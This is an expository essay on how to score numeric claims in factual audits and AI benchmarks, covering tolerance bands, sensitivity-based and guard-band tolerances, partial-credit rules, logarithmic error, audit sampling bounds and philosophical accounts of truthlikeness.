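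The floor matters most when the reference value is zero or close to it. *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contains 146 problems in analysing data on which genes are active in which parts of a tissue. In one, the model has to standardise each gene's readings, by subtracting the gene's average and dividing by its spread, and then report the average for the gene Gad2. The correct answer is exactly zero, because the average has been subtracted, but rounding in the computation may produce something like 0.0000001. That answer fails under a relative band, since any percentage of zero is zero. *SpatialBench* allows an absolute error of 0.05 instead.

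Yang and Wang (2026) use the combined formula in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, which tests language models on mechanics problems. They set a separate floor for each family of problems and use it only for quantities that can lie near zero. This is sensible because the floor is in the units of the quantity. A floor of 2 is negligible for a count of volunteers, but it would accept almost any answer for a person's height in metres.

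### Where one percentage fails

It would be convenient to grade everything at 5%, but the results are sometimes absurd. Five per cent of the year 1985 is 99 years, so an auditor who applied the formula to dates would accept that a 1985 event took place in 1886, or that it will take place in 2084. Dates need an absolute band in days or years, or an exact match. (A claim that something happened "41 years ago" is different. It gives a length of time, which has a meaningful zero, and 5% of it is about two years.)

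Temperatures have the same problem, though less obviously. A 5% tolerance on 20 °C is 1 °C. The same temperature in Fahrenheit is 68 °F, and 5% of that is 3.4 °F, or about 1.9 °C, so the tolerance is nearly twice as wide for a weather report in Fahrenheit.

A percentage band can be too narrow for small counts. If the correct answer is 12, a 5 per cent band allows an error of only 0.6, so an answer of 11 fails. This may be right for the number of jurors on a case but harsh for the number of people at a bus stop, and a fixed percentage treats both questions the same way.

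Percentage tolerances are ambiguous. If the reference value is 40%, "within 5%" could mean within five percentage points, from 35% to 45%, or within 5% of the value, from 38% to 42%. For a reference value of 4%, the two readings give 0% to 9% and 3.8% to 4.2%. Workman and colleagues use percentage points. When a model has to report what share of cells belongs to each type, their grader typically allows an error of 3 to 5 points per type, which they write as "±3-5%". A tolerance of this size doesn't ensure that the model has put the types in the right order, although they say it does. If one type makes up 12% of the cells and another 8%, a model that swaps the two figures is only 4 points off on each.

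A tolerance based on relative error can pass or fail the same claim depending on its wording, because people can state either a share or its complement. Suppose that 98% of patients survived an operation. The claim "95% survived" has a relative error of about 3%, so it passes at a 5% tolerance. The claim "5% died" is equivalent, but the reference value is now 2%, so the relative error is 150% and the claim fails. Measuring error in percentage points avoids this, since both claims are off by three points. But percentage points are too generous for rare events. Death rates of 1% and 4% are only three points apart, and few people would call them close.

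### Where 5% comes from

A 5% margin is common in tests of how well models read charts, where it has a clear rationale. In *ChartQAPro*, Masry, Islam and colleagues (2025) ask 1,948 questions about 1,341 charts and accept numbers within 5% of the reference answer. They adapted relaxed accuracy, a measure they credit to two earlier benchmarks, PlotQA (Methani and colleagues, 2020) and ChartQA (2022).

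Many charts don't print their values, so a reader has to estimate them from the height of a bar or the position of a line. Masry and colleagues point out that nobody can read a value such as 1.5603 off a picture. The margin allows for this imprecision, whether the reader is a person or a model.

The 5% tolerance doesn't apply to every answer. Years must match exactly, since otherwise 2008 would count as 2009. Multiple-choice answers and true-or-false verdicts must also match exactly. Labels and other words are scored by how closely their spelling matches the reference. Small counts need no separate rule, because if a graph has two peaks, 5% of two is 0.1 and only "2" passes.

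The rationale for a tolerance band is weaker when the chart prints its values. In one question, the model must work out what percentage of small business owners would identify as male if the figure fell by ten percentage points. The correct answer is 63%. If the chart labels the original figure, the model only has to subtract, but a 5% relative tolerance would still accept an answer of 60%, which is an arithmetic mistake.

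Ran and colleagues also use 5%, but their models write a program that calculates the answer from numbers stated in the problem, so the difficulty of reading bars by eye can't justify that figure. Some margin is still useful because textbooks round their answers and use different constants. Yang and Wang allow 1% on their standard mechanics problems, which are a similar kind of task. Ran and colleagues checked whether a looser limit would change their findings by regrading some answers at 10% and 20%, which is good practice. Still, an auditor who borrows 5% for claims about populations or budgets should first ask what the margin needs to allow for.

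### SimpleQA's old rule and the ranges that replaced it

SimpleQA used a language model as its grader and instructed it to accept a number only if it was correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. The reference answer "8,282" has four significant figures, so only 8,282 was correct. If the question writer had recorded the answer as "8.3 thousand", anything from 8,250 to 8,350 would have rounded to it, and the reply "8,333" would have been correct. The width of the band therefore depended on how many digits the question writer happened to copy from the source.

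Haas and colleagues tested how well this worked when they made *SimpleQA Verified*, a revised set of 1,000 questions. They collected responses from several models, had the old grader mark each response ten times with increased randomness, and read the responses whose marks disagreed most. Approximately correct numbers recurred among these responses. In their example, the question is how many stars per hour the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify by 1913. The reference answer is 200, and a model answered three a minute, which is 180 an hour.

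The old rule doesn't settle this, because nothing shows whether the zeros in "200" are significant. If they aren't, 180 is correct because it rounds to 200, but otherwise it is wrong.

Haas and colleagues removed the instruction and wrote an acceptable range into each numeric reference answer. The grader now only has to see whether the response falls inside the range. Someone still has to judge how close is close enough, but that person does it once for each question, before any model has answered, and anyone can inspect the result. They sorted the numeric questions into four groups:

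| Group | Typical answers | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | counts up to 50, constants, values fixed by definition | 89 (44%) |
| About 1% either way | quantities from 51 to 10,000, such as lengths, areas and vote counts | 84 (42%) |
| About 5% either way | quantities above 10,000, such as large populations and national budgets | 12 (6%) |
| Excluded | identifiers, codes and faulty data | 16 (8%) |

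The figure of 8,282 volunteers has a 1% tolerance, so the accepted range is 8,199 to 8,365 and the model's answer of 8,333 is now correct. The change is less lenient than this example suggests, because nearly half of the numeric questions still require an exact match and only twelve have a tolerance as wide as 5%. If the question about Annie Jump Cannon had a 1% tolerance, the accepted range would be 198 to 202, and the answer of 180 would be wrong.

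Grouping numbers by size makes the tolerance jump between groups. A reference value of 9,900 gets a band of 99 either way, while 10,100 gets 505, so an answer that is off by 300 is wrong in the first case and right in the second. Haas and colleagues reason that very large quantities tend to be estimates. They often are, but the 5% group also includes large vote counts, which officials tally one vote at a time. Suppose a candidate wins by 1,020,000 votes to 980,000. A 5% band around the winner's total reaches down to 969,000, so an answer that gives the winner fewer votes than the loser could pass.

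Haas and colleagues seem to have treated the groups as a guide rather than a formula. They give a cycle race of 105 km a range of 103 to 107 km, which is nearly 2% either way. They list coordinates in the 1% group, but their range for the longitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, is much narrower. The reference value is 33.7738 degrees, and they accept 33.7586 to 33.8022, roughly 1.6 km to the west and 3 km to the east. A 1% band would extend about a third of a degree, or some 36 km, either way.

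They were right to depart from the percentage. Longitude is measured from Greenwich, a starting point as arbitrary as the calendar's, so a percentage band would give cities far from Greenwich more leeway than cities near it. London lies about 0.13 degrees west of Greenwich, so a 1% band there would be less than 100 metres either way.

### The exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle

One question in *SimpleQA Verified* asks for "the exact number" of people who visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The reference answer is 2,111,578, but the grader accepts any of the 211,158 whole numbers within 5% of it, from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157.

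In Haas and colleagues' example, a model answered 2,111,532, which is 46 visitors short, an error of about 0.002%. The old grader marked this incorrect, and the new one marks it correct. If the aim is to measure what a model has learned, the new mark seems fair. A model that gets the first five digits right has learned something about the castle's attendance, and it would be misleading to grade it the same as a model that answers 500,000.

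But a 5% band is much wider than this case requires, since a 0.01% band would also have accepted the answer. At 5%, a model that has learned only that the castle gets about 2.1 million visitors a year can fill in the last five digits at random and pass. A model that gives the figure for the wrong year can also pass if attendance differed by less than 5% between the two years.

An audit of false statements should also consider the answer's wording. The answer falsely presented 2,111,532 as "the exact number" of people who came and falsely attributed it to official figures, instead of giving an estimate of about 2.1 million. Someone who copied the sentence into a report would repeat the error, though it would rarely matter. A knowledge test can give credit for this answer, but an audit that reports a falsehood rate shouldn't count it as true without disclosing that choice.

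The simplest fix would be to let the question's wording override the band, so that "exact" always requires an exact match. An auditor could also keep the band and delete "exact" from the question. Either change would make the question and the grading rule require the same precision.

### Bands set by reasonable disagreement

Another question in *SimpleQA Verified* asks how long Prafullachandra Natwarlal Bhagwati was Chief Justice of India. The reference answer is 1 year and 161 days, with a margin of one day either way. A model answered 1 year and 162 days and gave the dates as July 12, 1985 to December 20, 1986. Counting both the first and last day gives 1 year and 162 days, and leaving one of them out gives 1 year and 161 days. People count both ways, so this question needs a margin of one day. A margin of 1% or 5% would be too wide, since even 1% of the term is more than five days.

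Workman and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure for SpatialBench:

1. Work out the answer in several ways that a competent analyst might choose.
2. Measure how far apart the results are.
3. Set the tolerance so that all of them pass and answers from wrong methods fail.
4. Test it with deliberate near misses, such as an answer that is off by one.

In one of their problems, a model must discard cells with too few detected molecules and report how many are left. The reference answer is 1,374,915 and the tolerance is 50 cells, which is less than 0.004%. Reasonable analysts might differ mainly on whether a cell with exactly 10 molecules is above or below the limit, and that changes the count only slightly. A wrong approach might discard 40% of the cells. A 5% band would allow an error of more than 68,000 cells, far more than the results of sound methods could differ.

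On other problems, reasonable methods differ more. The tolerances for filtering steps on a set of liver data range from 1,709 to 6,265 cells. This kind of tolerance depends on the question, and the size of the answer doesn't predict it well. SpatialBench has an answer above a million with a band narrower than 0.01%, while *SimpleQA Verified* allows 5% on a number of similar size.

An auditor can adapt the procedure to ordinary facts. If three careful sources put a city's population at 1.98, 2.05 and 2.11 million because they draw its boundary differently, the auditor can accept anything from 1.98 to 2.11 million. But if the speaker said "within the city limits", the auditor should score the claim against the figure for that boundary.

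The weak point is that somebody has to decide which analyses are "reasonable" enough to include in the comparison. A handful of them will probably not cover the whole range of defensible answers, so another sound method may give an answer just outside that range. Setting a band this way also takes much more work than picking a percentage. Workman and colleagues did it for 36 numeric problems with help from experts, but few auditors could do it for thousands of claims.

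### Bands set by sensitivity to the inputs

A small error in an input can become a large error in the answer. Suppose 100,000 people move to a region in a year and 95,000 leave, so net migration is 5,000. Someone who puts arrivals at 100,100, which is 0.1% too high, will get 5,100, which is 2% too high. A flat 1% tolerance band would mark that answer wrong, even though the same slip would be trivial in most other calculations.

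Yang and Wang deal with this by measuring how sensitive each answer is to its inputs. For an answer *y* and inputs *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, they calculate

κ = the largest value of |∂ ln *y* / ∂ ln *x*ⱼ| over all the inputs

In words, κ is the percentage by which the answer changes when the most influential input changes by 1%. They estimate it by moving each input up and down by 0.1% and solving the problem again. The relative tolerance is then

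*r* = max(1%, 0.1% × κ)

So the tolerance is the error that a 0.1% slip in the most influential input would cause, but never less than 1%. In the migration example the most influential input is arrivals, and κ is 100,000 ÷ 5,000 = 20:

| Arrivals | Departures | Net migration | κ | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 2 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 95,000 | 5,000 | 20 | 2% |
| 100,000 | 98,000 | 2,000 | 50 | 5% |
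| 100,000 | 99,000 | 1,000 | 100 | none: problem dropped |

Yang and Wang discard any problem with κ above 50, which caps the tolerance at 5%. This seems right, since an answer that swings so much with its inputs says little about whether the solver understood the problem. (They apply sensitivity only to their harder set of problems. The standard set gets a flat 1%, with the same floors.)

They also check that the tolerance is tight enough to reject wrong methods. For each problem in the harder set, they list the textbook shortcuts a careless solver might take, and they keep the problem only if every shortcut misses at least one of the requested numbers by more than 10%. For example, in a problem about a curved strip that snaps from one shape to another, a common shortcut gets the critical force right to within 0.3% but misses the bending moment at the clamp by 68%. No sensible tolerance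 on the force alone would catch this mistake, because the force is nearly correct even though the method is wrong.

In an audit, this method suits figures calculated from other figures, especially small differences between large numbers, such as trade balances, budget deficits and changes in a death rate. It doesn't work for a claim like "8,282 volunteers served" because there are no inputs to vary.

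### Guard bands for an uncertain reference value

Everything so far assumes that the reference value is right. Factory inspectors can't assume this, because their gauges have errors. If a shaft may be at most 50.10 mm thick, and a gauge accurate to 0.02 mm reads 50.09 mm, the shaft could be within the limit or over it.

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, a group of international standards bodies, addressed this in a 2012 guide on measurement uncertainty and conformity assessment, usually cited as JCGM 106. The inspector leaves the tolerance alone and moves the point at which she accepts or rejects a shaft by a distance called the guard band. She often makes the guard band as wide as the gauge's uncertainty, the margin that covers the true value about 95% of the time. To protect the buyer from oversized shafts, she can accept only those that read 50.08 mm or less. She can instead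 protect the manufacturer from losing good shafts by rejecting only those that read more than 50.12 mm.

In a factual audit, the claim is known exactly and the reference value is uncertain, but the arithmetic is the same. Let *T* be the tolerance and *U* the uncertainty of the reference value. A claim is clearly within tolerance if it differs from the reference value by no more than *T* − *U*, and clearly outside if it differs by more than *T* + *U*.

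Suppose the police estimate a crowd at 10,000, give or take 200, and the auditor allows an error of 500. A claim of 10,300 passes because it is off by at most 500, even if only 9,800 people came. A claim of 10,800 fails because it is off by at least 600, even if 10,200 came. A claim of 10,600 is undecided because it would be off by 400 if 10,200 people came and by 800 if 9,800 did.

How an auditor should treat undecided claims depends on which mistake is worse. An auditor who publicly accuses a speaker of falsehood should count only clear failures as false. One who is approving a system that gives medical doses should accept only clear passes. An auditor with no reason to favour either side can report a range. With 40 clear failures and 12 undecided claims among 400, the falsehood rate is between 10% and 13%.

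If *U* is larger than *T*, no claim can clearly pass. *SimpleQA Verified* may have some questions like this. Haas and colleagues dropped numeric questions when sources differed from the reference answer by more than 5%, but many of the remaining questions have a band of only 1%. On a question with a 1% band, a model that repeats a reputable source's figure will be marked wrong if that figure is 3% away from the reference answer.

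It's better to avoid the problem by making the reference value more certain. Yang and Wang solve every problem by two independent methods and keep it only if the answers agree to one part in a million. On their harder problems, they also require every alternative reading of the question to give an answer within a third of the tolerance. When Masry and colleagues had people check ChartQAPro's reference answers, the checkers accepted differences of less than 1% in values estimated by eye, compared with the 5% allowed for models. Few historical or social statistics can be established this precisely, and a guard band is worth using for the rest.

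### The objection to any cutoff

With a 5% band, a claim that is off by 4.9% is scored as true and a claim that is off by 5.1% is scored as false, even though they are almost equally accurate. The claim that is off by 5.1% also gets the same score as one that is off by 500%, which is far less accurate.

This resembles the sorites argument against drawing a line for "tall", but an auditor who picks 5% has a better answer, because she doesn't have to say that claims become false at that point. She can report that 12% of the claims were off by more than 5%, which is exact whether or not 5% is the right cutoff. Shortening this to "12% of the claims were false" is a problem because readers will assume that the other 88% were true.

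The exact position of the cutoff matters less when fewer claims lie near it. If only 3 of 400 claims have errors between 4% and 6%, moving the cutoff anywhere in that range changes the falsehood rate by at most 0.75 percentage points. Auditors can count these claims and publish the number. Test designers can also choose questions on which few answers will land near the cutoff. Yang and Wang's rule about shortcuts has this effect, because a solver who uses the right method and rounds a little should be within 1% to 5%, while one who takes a shortcut misses at least one number by more than 10%.

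The objection is harder to answer when errors bunch together. If one model is always 4.9% too high and another is always 5.1% too high, their falsehood rates are 0% and 100%, although hardly anyone could tell them apart in use. A guard band doesn't help, since it replaces one sharp line with two. The objection also has force when a single verdict has consequences, as when a regulator fines a company for each false statement. A company fined for a 5.1% error can fairly ask why its competitor paid nothing for a 4.9% error. Having announced the limit in advance shows only that the regulator applied the same rule to both.

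Both difficulties arise because the auditor measured the size of each error and then discarded it. She can instead record the error next to the verdict, which takes almost no extra work because the grader has to calculate it anyway.

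## Partial credit by the size of the error

Once an auditor has recorded how far off each claim is, she can give each one partial credit between 0 and 1 based on the size of its error, instead of passing every claim within 5% and failing the rest.

Giving partial credit by the size of the error avoids a sharp cutoff between right and wrong. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark whose answers are nearly all numbers, gives the example of a model that answers 543.1 million when the correct answer is 543 million. The answer is wrong if the grader allows no error and right if she allows 0.1%, but with partial credit it loses only a small fraction of a mark.

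Partial credit also gets more information out of each claim. Suppose a developer improves a model so that its typical error on budget figures falls from 4% to 1%. The average error shows the improvement, but the pass rate doesn't, because a 5% band passes nearly all the figures both before and after, and a strict grader fails nearly all of them both times. *WirelessBench* (2026), a set of problems about wireless networks, makes the related criticism that exact matching treats harmless imprecision the same as errors of unit or magnitude that would be dangerous in use.

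### Scoring 112 when the answer is 100

The simplest rule is linear. Write *e* for the relative error and *z* for the error at which the score reaches zero:

score = max(0, 1 − *e*/*z*)

The answer 112 has a relative error of 12%. It earns 0.88 if *z* is 100%, 0.40 if *z* is 20%, and nothing if *z* is 10%.

*DePlot* (2022), which describes a system for turning charts into tables, uses a variant. It subtracts the relative error from 1, so an answer of 112 scores 0.88 when the correct answer is 100, but it gives no credit if the error exceeds a chosen limit. *DePlot* criticises an earlier measure, which had no such limit, for giving credit to very large errors. Under that measure, an answer of 180 would still score 0.2. But the limit brings back a sudden drop in score. If it is 10%, an answer of 110 scores 0.9 and an answer of 111 scores 0.

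A logarithmic rule counts the factor by which an answer is wrong. Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?*, collected Fermi problems, which are questions that people can only estimate, such as how many dump trucks it would take to empty Mount Everest. They borrowed their scoring from Fermi problem contests. With *c* and *R* again standing for the claimed and reference values, it is

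score = max(0, 1 − ⅓ × |log₁₀(*c*/*R*)|)

An answer loses a third of the mark for each factor of ten it is off by, so it scores zero if it is off by a factor of a thousand or more. The base-10 logarithm of 1.12 is about 0.049, so an answer of 112 scores 0.98 when the true value is 100. This leniency suits the task because the models that Kalyan and colleagues tested were off by a factor of a hundred on average. The rule would be too lenient for an audit of recorded facts, where an answer of 80,000 volunteers would score 0.67 when the true number is 8,282.

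Another approach is to apply several tolerance bands and average the verdicts. *Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presented VSI-Bench, which asks models about videos of rooms, for example how far the keyboard is from the television. Even people can't answer such questions exactly, so the grader checks whether the error is below 5%, below 10%, and so on up to 50%. The score, called mean relative accuracy, is the share of these ten tests that the answer passes. If the true value is 100, the answer 112 fails the two strictest tests and passes the other eight, so it earns 0.8. Credit therefore falls in ten small steps instead of one large one, but an answer that is off by one can still lose most or all of its credit when the true count is small. If a room has three cabinets, the answer "four" is 33% off and earns 0.4. If it has two, the answer "three" is 50% off and earns nothing.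 The measure is still in use, for instance in *ReTAC* (2026), another work on reasoning about video.

Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSkill*, average over tolerances too, but give the strict ones more weight. Their system finds tasks that an AI agent failed and writes instructions to help it do better. While it is learning, the system scores answers at five tolerances τ, from 0 to 10%, with weights of 1/(1 + 20τ). The weights add up to 3.33, and the score is the weight of the tolerances that the answer meets, divided by this total:

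| Tolerance | Weight | Score if this is the strictest tolerance met |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 2.5% | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.10 |

An answer of 112 misses all five and earns nothing. The system then treats any score below 0.8 as a failure. An inexact number can score at most 0.70, so every inexact number fails, just as it would under strict matching.

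*DeepWeb-Bench* (2026), a test of research with web sources, gives only full marks, half marks or nothing. A ratio or sum of money within 10% of the correct answer can earn full marks. One outside that range earns half marks if its sign and direction are right. If the correct answer is 100, both 112 and 100,000 would therefore earn 0.5, which seems far too generous for 100,000.

Here are the rules side by side, with two larger errors and the volunteers for comparison:

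| Scoring rule | 112 for 100 | 50 for 100 | 200 for 100 | 8,333 for 8,282 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, zero at 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Linear, zero at 100% | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Logarithmic, zero at a factor of 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| Ten thresholds | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Five weighted tolerances | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Half marks for sign and direction | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

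So 112 can earn anything from 0 to 0.98. Most of this spread comes from where each score reaches zero, and little from the shape of the curve. If both reach zero at 120, a linear score gives 112 a mark of 0.40 and a logarithmic score gives it 0.38. An auditor who gives up tolerance bands therefore still has to choose where the score reaches zero, and that choice affects her results, but a small change in it has only a small effect. Moving the zero point from 20% to 22% raises the linear mark for 112 from 0.40 to 0.45, whereas moving a tolerance from 11% to 13% would turn a fail into a pass.

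Fine-grained scores also need accurate reference values. *ReVSI* (2026), a rebuilt version of VSI-Bench, reports that noisy 3D scans made some of the original reference answers inaccurate. If a true value of 107 was recorded as 100, an answer of 112 gets 0.8 under the ten-threshold rule, even though it is less than 5% off and should get full marks.

### Why relative error is lopsided

In the table, the linear score that reaches zero at 100% error gives half marks for an answer of 50 and none for an answer of 200, though both differ from the true value of 100 by a factor of two. This happens because a positive quantity can't be underestimated by more than 100% but can be overestimated by any amount. For the same true value, a claim of 1 has an error of 99%, while a claim of 10,000, which is wrong by the same factor, has an error of 9,900%.

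A speaker can exploit scoring by percentage error by guessing low. Suppose he knows that a figure is either 50 or 200, with equal probability. If he says 50, his error is 0% or 75%, which averages 37.5%. If he says 200, his error is 300% or 0%, which averages 150%. If he says 100, his average error is 75%. Even if he answers zero to every question, his error never exceeds 100%, and *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) notes that this can make a forecast of all zeros look better than a real one. *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection* (Tofallis, 2015) says that businesses use average percentage error more than any other measure of forecast accuracy, and that few of them know it favours methods whose predictions are too low.

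The auditor can fix this problem by taking the logarithm of the claimed value divided by the true one. For a true value of 100, a claim of 200 gives log₁₀ 2 = 0.30 and a claim of 50 gives log₁₀ 0.5 = −0.30, so halving and doubling count equally. The speaker choosing between 50 and 200 no longer gains by guessing low. If the auditor squares the logarithms before averaging, the speaker's best answer is 100, the geometric mean of the two possibilities. Tofallis proves this result in general for fitted models.

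Some forecasters instead divide the error by the average of the claimed and true values. This caps the error at 200%, but *A Framework for Evaluating Epidemic Forecasts* (2017) finds it heavily biased towards large predictions. If the true value is 100, a claim of 150 has an error of 40% and a claim of 50 has an error of 67%. Whether that is a bias depends on how one thinks errors arise. Both claims are off by 50, but the first is off by a factor of 1.5 and the second by a factor of 2. *Optimal prediction of positive-valued spatial processes* (2024) distinguishes additive from multiplicative errors, and treats multiplicative errors as the natural kind for positive quantities. That seems right for a guess at a city's population, which may easily be out by a factor of two, but wrong for reading a bar off a chart, where a reader is about as likely to be 5 units too high as 5 too low.

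Logarithms fail when the true value is zero. In this case, *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction* (2026), which uses a linear score, gives full marks for an answer of zero and none for any other answer. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares predicted with actual numbers of people completing study programmes. The actual number was zero in 209 of 608 cases, so the study adds one to both numbers before dividing. This works for counts of people, but for measurements the result depends on the units. If a plant is 0.4 m tall and someone says 0.8 m, adding one makes the claim look 29% too high in metres and 98% too high in centimetres. For quantities that can be negative, such as a budget balance, an auditor needs absolute errors instead.

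The sign of the logarithm also shows whether an estimate is too high or too low. *Alternatives to accuracy and bias metrics based on percentage errors*, a report from Los Alamos National Laboratory, recommends two summaries based on the ratio of predicted to observed values. One is the median logarithm with its sign, which shows whether a model tends to predict too high or too low. The other ignores the sign and measures the typical size of the model's errors. The signed median can distinguish a speaker who exaggerates every figure from one who errs in both directions, which a falsehood rate can't do.

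### How financial auditors add up partial errors

Financial auditors have long counted errors by size. In monetary unit sampling, an auditor samples the individual euros in a set of accounts and checks the invoice that each sampled euro belongs to. If an invoice recorded at €100 should have been €95, it has a taint of 5%:

taint = (recorded amount − correct amount) ÷ recorded amount

Suppose a ledger of invoices, each under €10,000, adds up to €1,000,000. The auditor picks a random starting point and takes every 10,000th euro, which gives her a sample of 100 invoices. An invoice for €5,000 is ten times as likely to come up as one for €500. She finds that 98 of the invoices are correct, one has a taint of 40% and one has a taint of 5%.

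Each sampled euro stands for 10,000 euros in the ledger. Her best estimate of the total overstatement is therefore (40% + 5%) × €10,000 = €4,500. But she could have been lucky, so she also calculates an upper bound. For this she uses factors from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare events turn up. At 95% confidence, the factor is 3.00 if she found no errors, 4.75 if she found one and 6.30 if she found two. (The factor of 3.00 means that if such samples contained three errors on average, only about 5% of them would contain none.) She starts with the factor for no errors. For each error she found, largest taint first, she then adds the increase in the factor multiplied by the taint:

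| Part of the bound | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that the sample may have missed | 3.00 × €10,000 | €30,000 |
| The 40% taint | 1.75 × 40% × €10,000 | €7,000 |
| The 5% taint | 1.55 × 5% × €10,000 | €775 |
| Upper bound | | €37,775 |

She can be about 95% confident that the ledger is overstated by no more than €37,775, or 3.8%. Had she counted both invoices as entirely false, the bound would have been 6.30 × €10,000 = €63,000. Of the €37,775, €30,000 is an allowance for errors the sample may have missed, which only a larger sample would reduce.

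The taint is the error divided by the recorded amount, which is the claim, while relative error is divided by the correct amount. For the €100 invoice, the relative error is 5 ÷ 95, or 5.3%. Dividing by the claim reverses the lopsidedness. An overstatement can't exceed 100%, but an invoice recorded at €10 that should be €1,000 is understated by 9,900%. Such an invoice is also unlikely to come up in the sample, and an invoice missing from the ledger never will. The method therefore suits an auditor worried about overstated assets more than one looking for hidden debts.

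A fact-checker can't use all of this, because errors in different units, such as 51 volunteers and 3 km, can't be added together. She can use the bound if she first converts each error to a score between 0 and 1. If she samples 100 claims at random and finds two errors, scored 0.40 and 0.05, the same arithmetic puts the average error score for all the claims at no more than 3.8%.

### Popper's measure of closeness to the truth

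These rules all need a scale, and many claims have none. Philosophers have tried to say in general when one falsehood is closer to the truth than another. They call this closeness truthlikeness or verisimilitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) opens with the example of the number of planets in the solar system. There are eight, so "nine" is false, but it is much closer to the truth than "nine billion". It is arguably also closer to the whole truth than the true claim that there are either more or fewer than nine.

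A claim's closeness to the truth is different from its probability. "Either it is raining or it isn't" is certain to be true, but it gives none of the details of a full and correct answer. *Supplement to Truthlikeness* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022) describes this as the difference between seeming true and resembling the complete truth.

Karl Popper proposed the first definition in 1963. He thought that science advances by refuting theories, and he wanted to explain how a new theory could be an improvement even if it was false as well. On his definition, theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if two conditions hold:

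- A implies every truth that B implies.
- A implies no falsehood that B does not also imply.

A must also do strictly better than B on at least one of them.

In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, on this definition, no false theory is ever closer to the truth than another. Suppose that the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Theory A holds that it is cold, rainy and windy, and theory B that it is cold, dry and still. A seems closer to the truth. But the proof runs as follows:

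1. A is false, so it implies at least one falsehood, such as "it is cold".
2. Suppose A implies a truth that B does not, such as "it is rainy". Then A also implies "it is cold and rainy". This is false, and B does not imply it, because B does not imply that it is rainy. So A gains a truth only by gaining a falsehood too.
3. Suppose B implies a falsehood that A does not, such as "it is dry". Then B also implies "if it is cold, it is dry". Logicians count this as true, because it isn't cold. A can't imply it, since A implies "it is cold" and would then have to imply "it is dry" as well. So A avoids a falsehood only by losing a truth. (Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (1)* sets out this half of the proof in general form.)
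4. Whenever A does better on one condition it does worse on the other, so A is not closer to the truth than B.

The argument doesn't depend on the weather, so it applies to any false theory. If we compared only the truths that theories imply, as Popper was tempted to do, any addition to a false theory would count as an improvement. For example, "there are nine planets, all made of green cheese" would count as closer to the truth than "there are nine planets".

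### Counting likenesses, and Miller's objection

Tichý and Risto Hilpinen instead judged a description by its similarity to the truth. In the weather example, we can count how many of the three features a description gets wrong. "Cold, rainy and windy" gets one wrong, "cold, dry and windy" two, and "cold, dry and still" all three. An auditor does the same thing when she gives an answer 80% for naming four of the five people.

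When a claim leaves something open, the usual suggestion is to average over the possibilities it allows. "It is hot" allows four kinds of weather, which differ from the actual weather in 0, 1, 1 and 2 features, so its average distance from the truth is 1. (The table in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 1.3, which seems to be a slip.) The false claim "hot, rainy and still" also has a distance of 1. One could instead add up the distances. "It is hot" would then score 4, and "cold, dry and windy", which gets two features wrong, would count as closer to the truth with a score of 2. Nobody has proved that either method is right.

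Miller had a more basic objection. Call the weather "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. Anyone who knows whether it is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan can work out whether it is hot, rainy and windy, and the reverse, so the two vocabularies can describe exactly the same facts. The actual weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. But the number of mistakes now depends on the vocabulary:

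| Description | Wrong about hot, rainy, windy | Wrong about hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy and windy | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Cold, dry and still | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The problem also arises when both ways of describing the facts are perfectly normal. For weather, it may be enough to reply that "rainy" is a real feature and "Minnesotan" is a philosopher's invention. But suppose a painter lived from 1900 to 1980 and died at 80. One answer gives her dates as 1910 to 1980, which would make her 70 when she died. Another gives 1910 to 1990, which would make her 80. If the grader checks the years of birth and death, the first answer has one mistake and the second has two. If the grader checks the year of birth and the age at death, the first has two mistakes and the second has one.

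An auditor can fix her list of parts in advance, as she would a tolerance band. But doing so doesn't show that her list is better than another, so she shouldn't read much into small differences between these scores.

### Why an average error is not a falsehood rate

Suppose two speakers make 100 claims each. One is off by 1% every time. The other is exactly right 99 times and once gives double the true figure. Both have an average relative error of 1%. A strict grader would report falsehood rates of 100% and 1%, and a grader with a 5% band would report 0% and 1%. The average hides a large difference between the speakers for someone who wants to rely on a single figure.

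For the same reason, an average score of 0.88 does not mean that 12% of claims were false. Every claim might have been 12% too high, or 88% of claims might have been exactly right and the rest scored zero. An average of uncapped errors can be even less informative. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) warns that one large relative error can inflate the average. If the second speaker's single mistake had been a hundredfold overestimate, the average error would have been 99%.

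Two models can have similar pass rates but different graded scores. *PhysMent* (2026), a benchmark of physics problems, reports both measures. GPT-5.5 solved 50.0% of the problems and had an average graded score of 0.583, because it earned partial credit on others. GLM-5 solved 45.2% but averaged only 0.351, because it often reached the right final value while missing intermediate ones. The gap between the two models is about 5 percentage points in pass rate and 23 in graded score.

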